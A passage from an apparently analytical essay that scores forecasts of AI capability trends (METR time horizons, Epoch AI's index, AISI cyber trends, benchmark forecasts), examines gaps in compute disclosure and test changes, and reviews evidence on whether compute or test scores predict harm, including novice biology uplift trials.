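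One such alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose the chance of a real acceleration in a given period is 20% and the detector catches 90% of them. True alarms then occur in 18% of periods and false ones in about 30%, so only 37% of alarms are correct. On the historical data, the ratio was 1.95, just below the level that triggers an alarm.

Other measures strengthen the detector's evidence for an acceleration. Epoch AI repeated the search with four measures of capability, including the index, a combined mathematics score and the time horizons measured by METR. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024, while the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. These measures share many of the same AI models and are far from independent. They show that progress sped up in 2024, but the dates differ by six months and the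 size of the change differs by a factor of two.

The index has kept rising at its faster pace. Epoch AI's estimate of 15 points a year used data up to December 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 is a rough test of that estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. Adding 15 points a year to that score gives 166 for September 2026. Starting from o1 (142.7 in December 2024) or o3 (147.1 in April 2025) gives 168. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the projection from o1-mini is only 152.

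Only the last eight or nine months of that stretch were new to the estimate, so this is a mild test. But the period covers several generations of models, and the estimate was off by at most two points, or under two months of progress. With the newer data, Epoch AI puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The slower rise for models without reasoning supports the view that reasoning models caused most of the acceleration, regardless of the date the two joined lines give for it.

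### Measuring capability in hours of work

Unlike the index, METR's time horizon has a natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe how to calculate it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and security that take people between one second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' estimates instead. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

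For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. At a ratio of five, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and on 20% of five-hour tasks.

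The last step is to regress log h linearly on the model's release date. The data cover 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this exponential curve fits the early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola in h. METR doesn't fit an S-curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing.

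Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the slope hardly changes. For a threshold stated in hours, the absolute length of the horizon matters too. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Models performed as their horizons predicted only when job length was measured by the contractors' times. At a doubling time of 207 days, a factor of 5 to 18 corresponds to 16 to 28 months of progress. If a law set its threshold at "eight hours of skilled work" without specifying whose work, the date when models cross it would be uncertain by more than a year, even with a perfect forecast of the trend.

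### Scoring METR's trend on the models of 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, 273 days later. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of both models on an enlarged set of tasks and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(273/207) ≈ 2.5, to 150 minutes, by late November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

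The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1 and fell outside the interval. But the starting value is also uncertain (interval 32 to 106 minutes), and the result depends on which model and version of the tasks the forecaster starts from.

| Starting model | Tasks | Starting horizon | Trend's forecast for late November | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Enlarged set | 60 min | 150 min | 320 min (170–729) |
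| o3 | Enlarged set | 121 min | 255 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original set | 56 min | 140 min | 289 min (110–1,268) |
| o3 | Original set | 94 min | 198 min | 289 min (110–1,268) |

All four forecasts are too low, but only the first falls outside the measured interval. On the original tasks, the ones available when Kwa and colleagues published the trend, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so wide that it includes a forecast less than half the central estimate. This is not enough to conclude that the trend failed, though the central estimates do point to faster growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days on the enlarged set and every 115 on the original one. Errors in the tasks affect both models alike, so the ratio of their horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone.

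In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements. The note put growth in the nine months after the paper at about sixfold, compared with about two and a half times under the 207-day trend. Two months later, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularisation, the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5 leaves 256 minutes, still well above the 150 minutes the trend predicted.

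Kwa and colleagues had seen signs that their long-run trend was already out of date. o3 lay further above it than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Extending that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast of 225 minutes for November 2025, which is closer to the result than the long-run forecast and falls inside the result's interval. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models. Their caution was reasonable at the time, but the long-run trend gave the worse forecast.

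METR now reports a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but that fit includes Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't test how well the trend predicts that model. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives about 500 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is too high. The fitted line therefore passes below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above Claude Opus 4.5, or both. A forecast that starts from a single model's result, rather than from the line, carries forward that model's distance from the line.

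### Six ways to forecast a test score

METR's trend is a single formula tested on a handful of models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from training compute or release date. It either predicts the benchmark score directly, or first predicts a general measure of the model's quality and converts that into a score with an S-curve.

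Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One combines results on other benchmarks, much as Ruan and colleagues did. The other is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group from all the earlier ones, a method called rolling-origin evaluation. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

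| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date. This favors calendar forecasts of the frontier, although each group had few frontier models and some forecasts reached only two months ahead. None of the six methods was a naïve forecast, which might have done almost as well over two months.

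For models in general the ranking is reversed, and training compute predicts scores better than release date. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all 38 models, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. Small models come out in the same month as large ones, and release date can't distinguish between them. A regulator could therefore use release dates to estimate when the best models will reach some level of capability, but would do better with compute when deciding which of this month's models to look at first.

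In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They made two forecasts for most benchmarks because a score depends heavily on the scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and try again after mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the forecast date, scored 80.9% according to Anthropic's release announcement. The higher forecast was about six points too high, which is within the error of the backtest, and faulty test cases in the benchmark may account for some of the gap. The lower forecast applies only to a scaffold as limited as the one used in the study, which capped each run at 50 messages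 and 2 million tokens, so the scores developers announce can't be used to check it.

On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% and 66%. This time the forecasts were too low, since Anthropic's own result for Claude Opus 4.5 was well above 66%. The third forecast was a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which 1 is the level of a human expert. They expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is reasonable for a forecast based on eight data points, but it is of little use for deciding whether to review a rule every year or every three years.

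The forecast dates also depended on the scaffold. Models were expected to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best public scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with the researchers' own simple scaffold. If a capability threshold didn't specify the scaffold, a developer and a regulator could disagree by almost two years about when a model should cross it.

### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a similar trend in hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI gave no new estimate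 because it was unclear whether the two models belonged to a new, faster trend.

A doubling time of eight months means growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. A government that planned its cyber defences using the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February estimate.

AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows how well the past data agreed with one another, but the next two models fell outside what it would have suggested. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and declines to present it as a prediction, so it would be unfair to count the miss as a failed forecast by AISI, although anyone who did use the curve as a forecast was wrong.

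The size of the miss is hard to measure. AISI tracks the 80% horizon on a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, and only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that results remain comparable. Without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

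Harder exercises suggest that the improvement was real. AISI also simulates attacks on small company networks that no one is defending and that the model can already access. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and another attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version had done worse. Forecasts that assign a single capability level to each release date miss improvements between versions, and so would a rule that required testing a model only once.

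### What experts expected

Trend extrapolations need to be compared with another forecasting method, and expert judgement is the obvious choice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts, people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters) and members of the public predicted METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median predictions for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

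On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians.

The experts' figures are close to what METR's original trend would have given. A rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.5 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of about 209 days, compared with the 204 days Kwa and colleagues found for the 80% horizon. At the rate AISI inferred from METR's newer data, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, the year-end figure would have been about 6 hours. The medians don't appear to reflect this acceleration, though individual forecasters may well have accounted for it.

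Further out, the panel expected slower progress than either trend implies. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the old trend reaches eight hours in February 2027 and the faster one in the autumn of 2026. These forecasts have not yet resolved, and the panel may still be right if progress slows. METR may also struggle to confirm the result, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

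Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs about twice as much as the experts did. Expert judgement, at least on this panel, seems to lag behind the trend lines, so it offers limited protection when those lines are too low.

### Whether the misses share a direction

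The September 2024 line for the index, METR's 207-day trend and both of AISI's cyber trends all underestimated later progress. If four forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would err in the same direction about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker than that because these misses were not independent. The first two both follow from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview contributed heavily to the other two. If we count them as two separate misses, both would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

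In contrast, the index has stayed close to its new line since 2024, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds was slightly too high. Forecasts are probably less likely to be too low for benchmarks with a maximum score, since results can exceed a score of 87% by at most 13 points. A time horizon has no maximum, so a structural break can push it far above the trend line.

The record supports using wide forecast intervals, with more room for faster progress than the long-run average would suggest, because recent progress has exceeded that average. It does not support simply adding extra growth to every trend, since progress could slow down as well as speed up. Ho and colleagues mention that slower growth in training compute could slow progress, while AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

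Choosing how much history to use remains difficult. Old data can mislead after a break, and the 143-day rate from 2024 would have forecast better than METR's long-run trend. But short series produce false alarms, and even AISI's shorter trend failed within three months. METR's enlarged data set gives a doubling time of 197 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. From Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, these rates project horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours in late November 2026. The choice of starting year changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold, a wider range than the original trend's 95% interval allows. All three projections exceed 16 hours, so METR's current tasks cannot show which came closest.

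## Missing compute figures and changing tests

To score a forecast, an analyst needs the outcome measured on the scale the forecaster used. If the forecast was based on training compute, the analyst also needs the new model's compute figure. For many recent frontier models, at least one of these figures is missing because developers keep their compute secret or because testers have changed the test or stopped using it.

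### Seven models with both figures

In an August 2026 preprint, Costa checked how often a model's training compute and METR time horizon are both public. The sample has 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Costa selected systems that mattered for this comparison, so the shares describe only the sample.

| | METR horizon | No METR horizon |
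|---|---|---|
| Training compute known | 7 | 36 |
| Training compute unknown | 19 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a horizon. About 18 would if the gaps were spread at random, but the two records cover different kinds of model. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, and none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

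METR's update log shows that it measured several open-weight systems in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa's sample has no open-weight systems because Costa took horizons only from METR's enlarged task set, and METR tested these models on its original tasks. An analyst could add them after converting their results from the original set to the enlarged one.

Many of the existing compute figures are rough. Using data from mid-2025, Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rates nine of the estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

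For some closed models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then read off the compute matching the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

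Compute estimates derived from test scores are useful for guessing which models a law covers, but they can't show whether compute predicts scores. Because they are calculated from the scores, they will fit them well whether or not the actual compute does.

### How the gaps bias a regression

Companies choose which compute figures to disclose, and METR prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI. Because the figures are not missing by chance, the remaining models may not be a fair sample.

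Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score and that better methods add 6 points a year. A closed model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 scores 50. An open-weight model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 scores 52, because it loses 10 points for compute and gains 12 for methods. If compute is known for only these two models, the line through them falls by 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The line predicts that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 will score 48, but it would actually score 78.

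With data on more models, adding the release date to the regression would correct this error. Adding the date wouldn't help if companies hide compute figures for reasons related to their models' scores. A developer whose model does unusually well for its compute has a motive to keep the figure secret, since it would show competitors how efficient its methods are. The models with known compute would be less efficient than others of the same date, and the regression would predict scores that are too low for the hidden ones. The fit would still look good because the hidden models aren't on the chart.

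Nobody outside the companies can measure the size of this effect, but the motive is real. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to data on training and compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. That claim bears directly on whether compute still predicts capability, but readers cannot check it.

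They also depend heavily on METR's measurements, which make up 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's record. The record includes 16 sources, but Costa calculates that the squares of their shares add up to 0.542, which makes it as concentrated as a record with 1/0.542 ≈ 1.85 equally large sources.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how errors in METR's task lengths would affect the time horizons and their trend. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still change if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

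### Converting a forecast to a new version of the test

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks (version 1.0) with a set of 228 (version 1.1), adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The accompanying table gives the horizons of seven models under both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
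| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Models that have taken both versions make it possible to convert results. Costa uses a simple linking equation:

g(Y_new) = α + β × g(Y_old) + ε

Y_old and Y_new are a model's results on the two versions, and ε is noise. The function g converts the results to a chosen scale, here a base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If β is above 1, the new version widens the gaps between models on this scale, so the same models appear to have improved faster.

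Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A forecast of 16-fold growth (four doublings) on version 1.0 therefore becomes 4.8 doublings, or 28-fold growth, on version 1.1. The interval for β gives a range of 17-fold to 47-fold. The forecast can still be scored on the new version, but the conversion alone makes the target uncertain by a factor of almost three.

The slope depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Fitting the same equation to the rounded figures in METR's table gives a slope of 1.26 for all seven models, slightly above Costa's value, probably because Costa copied the data after METR had corrected it. For the five models from 2025, the slope is 1.03, and their horizons are about 23% longer on average. That slope is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5, because it comes from only five models over a narrow range. But for a forecast that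 starts from a 2025 model, adding 23% may be a better conversion than Costa's.

A reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why GPT-4's horizon moved so much. It lets a task's difficulty for AI vary flexibly with the time humans need, instead of assuming that every doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Both GPT-4 versions are in this range, where a small change in success rates can shift the horizon a long way. The curve's shape also means that a constant doubling time doesn't imply constant progress in ability. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

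Converting scores between different benchmarks is even harder, because the result depends on the scale. Costa compares six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a revised exam with more answer options and harder reasoning. The slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 on plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who picks the scale after seeing the results could report either that the new exam widens the differences between models or that it leaves them unchanged.

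### Corrections to the calculation

METR's March 2026 correction changed the formula but not the tasks or the models' attempts. The penalty it removed had made the fitted curves too shallow, which tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file as of October, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, about 8% less than the 5.3 hours (320 minutes) published in January. A forecast can still be tested after a correction like this, because METR publishes its data and anyone can recalculate both the starting value and the outcome with the corrected formula.

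Other choices have no right answer, and they matter more as models approach the longest tasks in the set. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that every task under 15 minutes counted as passed, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results were now better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Using only METR's private tasks gave a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes.

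Extending the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 by another ten weeks gives a forecast of about eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That forecast is a third too low for all the tasks together and slightly too high for the private ones alone.

### Models beyond the end of the test

Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. A forecast that models would pass 16 hours by a certain date can therefore still be scored, but the test can't show whether a forecast of 40 hours was more accurate than one of 90. A forecaster who published a full probability distribution can still get credit for the probability placed above 16 hours.

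*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task models can do without writing out intermediate steps. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, came close to the limit of what their tasks could measure, so they could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. It therefore passed 7 minutes more than a year early, but it is unclear whether it has also reached 30 minutes.

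Testers can add harder tasks, but then the problem of conversion returns. METR added such tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR's staff scored evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Longer coding tasks could help to score the old forecasts because they extend the same scale. But a low score on tasks that also require judgement would not show that a forecast about coding was wrong, because those tasks measure something else.

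### Faulty questions

In 2026, OpenAI audited two tests of software repair, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Verified, it found test cases that reject correct solutions and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them. If 15% of the problems accepted only the official solution, a model that solved every problem correctly but with different code would score 85%, while a model that had memorized the official solutions would score 100%.

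The 87% that Pimpale and colleagues predicted for SWE-bench Verified can still be scored as a forecast of the published result on the original problems, but it is no longer a good guide to how well models repair software. Dropping the faulty problems creates a new test with a different scale. If developers publish their results problem by problem, an analyst can recalculate the older models' scores on the remaining problems, rerun the forecasting method and compare its prediction with the new result. Otherwise the forecast applies only to the original set of problems, and SWE-bench Pro can't replace SWE-bench Verified in the forecast unless some models have been tested on both.

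### Whether another benchmark can stand in

If a test is no longer usable, an analyst might score the forecast on a similar one. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that two standard ways of checking whether benchmarks measure the same thing can disagree. Zhu used 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools.

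The structural check tests whether the economic benchmarks share a pattern beyond what all twelve benchmarks have in common. It uses factor analysis, which finds patterns in the correlations between scores. Zhu decided beforehand to count a pattern only if it was stronger than random data of the same size would normally produce. Only one factor passed, the general one that all twelve share, so by this check the economic benchmarks don't measure anything separate.

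The predictive check hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. So the benchmarks contain some information that a single index loses, even though the structural check found only one factor. The result held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

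The gain is small, and three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so it doesn't show that economic ability is distinct. The remaining error matters more for scoring forecasts. Even the better prediction missed by about 0.43 standard deviations, so a substitute test can show only approximately whether a forecast was right. Benchmarks also agree partly because newer models do better on almost everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Two tests can therefore rank models from different years in the same order but rank two models released in the same month differently.

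### Data that would make scoring possible

Regulators are best placed to supply the missing compute figures, since the EU already requires providers to notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. The public wouldn't need exact figures. A figure rounded to the nearest half order of magnitude is off by at most a factor of 1.8. At the 18 MMLU points per tenfold increase in compute found for the Qwen1.5 models, rounding adds at most 4.5 points of error, well below the differences between developers. Rounded figures would also reveal less about a company's methods, particularly if regulators published them after a delay.

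Testers could collect more data without waiting for companies to disclose compute figures. If METR ran its current tasks on open-weight models whose compute is known, the number of models with both a compute figure and a test result would rise quickly. These results would not show how closed models compare. But the parameters of open-weight models stay available, so testers could run the same models again whenever a test changes. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them.

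Seven common models are too few for a reliable conversion. Costa calculates that they give an 80% chance of detecting a stretch of about 25%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To detect a stretch of 10% with the same noise and spread of scores, METR would need about 31 models and the MMLU comparison about 23. Fewer would be needed if the models covered the whole range of old scores. METR's seven leave a gap between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so adding a few models from 2024 would help more than adding several from the latest generation.

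Forecasters who fix a forecast in advance can also record the test version, the scaffold, the limit on inference compute and the scoring method. Costa wants them to specify how they will link a new version of the test to the old one. If testers keep the old tasks and scoring code, they can run a new model under both the original and the current conditions, at least until it reaches the top of the old scale.

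## Whether compute or test scores predict harm

A regulator who could perfectly forecast a model's test scores still wouldn't know how much harm the model will do. Researchers have tested how well compute predicts scores across thousands of models. They have only a few trials with volunteers and some incidents to show whether compute or scores predict harm, so they rely heavily on argument.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

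In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She argues in part that small models keep catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years.

Harm depends on more than a model's capability. If two developers use equal compute and only one trains its model for safety, a compute threshold treats both models alike. Risk also depends on the whole product. A company can chain several small models together, or connect one to search tools, without any single model coming near the threshold. The risks that researchers have tied to scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, already grow with size among models far below 10^25 FLOP. That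 evidence does not show that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in particular.

Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which trains language models and has a commercial stake in these rules. Cohere used her essay to brief policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. However, much of the essay's evidence comes from public leaderboards and published papers that anyone can check.

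Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker's essay by name within weeks, defending compute only as a first filter. They would handle many risks without compute thresholds. For example, they would address discrimination in hiring through rules on how employers use AI, and apply privacy and copyright rules to general-purpose models of every size. A month before Hooker's essay, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had also proposed compute as a filter. It also proposed estimating the likelihood and severity of harm to help decide how much capability is too much.

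Hooker can be right that FLOP is a poor measure of risk while the filter still works, because a filter mainly has to avoid missing dangerous models. Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a threshold sorts them like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 9 | 60 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 130 |

The threshold misses one dangerous model in ten. Of the 69 models it flags, only 9 (13%) are dangerous. It classifies 139 of the 200 models correctly, or about 70%. Labeling every model harmless would be correct for 95% of them but would catch no dangerous ones, so overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a filter.

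Whether 60 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. If each alarm led to a review costing €1 million, an invented figure, the 69 reviews would cost about €7.7 million for each dangerous model found. If each alarm instead led to duties costing €20 million, the cost per dangerous model found would be about €153 million. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between misses and false alarms as a value judgement that somebody has to make openly.

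The defence holds only if the filter keeps missing just one dangerous model. Suppose that a year later four of the ten dangerous models are small, efficient ones below the threshold. The filter now catches six, again with 60 false alarms. A regulator that examines only flagged models would see fewer dangerous ones than last year and could easily conclude that models are getting safer. If it also examined a random 20 of the 134 models below the threshold, it would have a 48% chance of finding at least one of the four. Neither Hooker nor her critics have data on how many dangerous models a real threshold misses, and such data would help settle their disagreement more than another scaling law would.

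### From virology questions to a laboratory

Biology is the field where researchers have come closest to checking whether test scores predict harm. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in practical lab work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the text-only part of this test had risen more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025.

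AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* concluded that such systems risk "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". For that to happen, an amateur has to get the right answer from the model and then carry it out by hand.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the first step. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who used the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better on their own than when a novice was using them, so novices did not get the full benefit of the models' capability. The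 sample was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests.

Testing the second step requires a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

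Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 62.5%. AI users also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

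After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, ending just below the range Zhang, Knight and colleagues found for computer tasks. The two studies measured different things, so that small gap means little, but the drop in the central estimate from about 4 to 1.4 fits the idea that much of AI's help with producing good answers doesn't carry over to finishing experiments.

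The trial suggests some possible reasons why the models didn't help novices more. The models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that novices may not know enough to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, so better-trained users might have got more out of the same models.

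### What the null result can exclude

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so a result of "no significant difference" could miss a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. A threefold increase falls outside that interval, so the trial is evidence against one.

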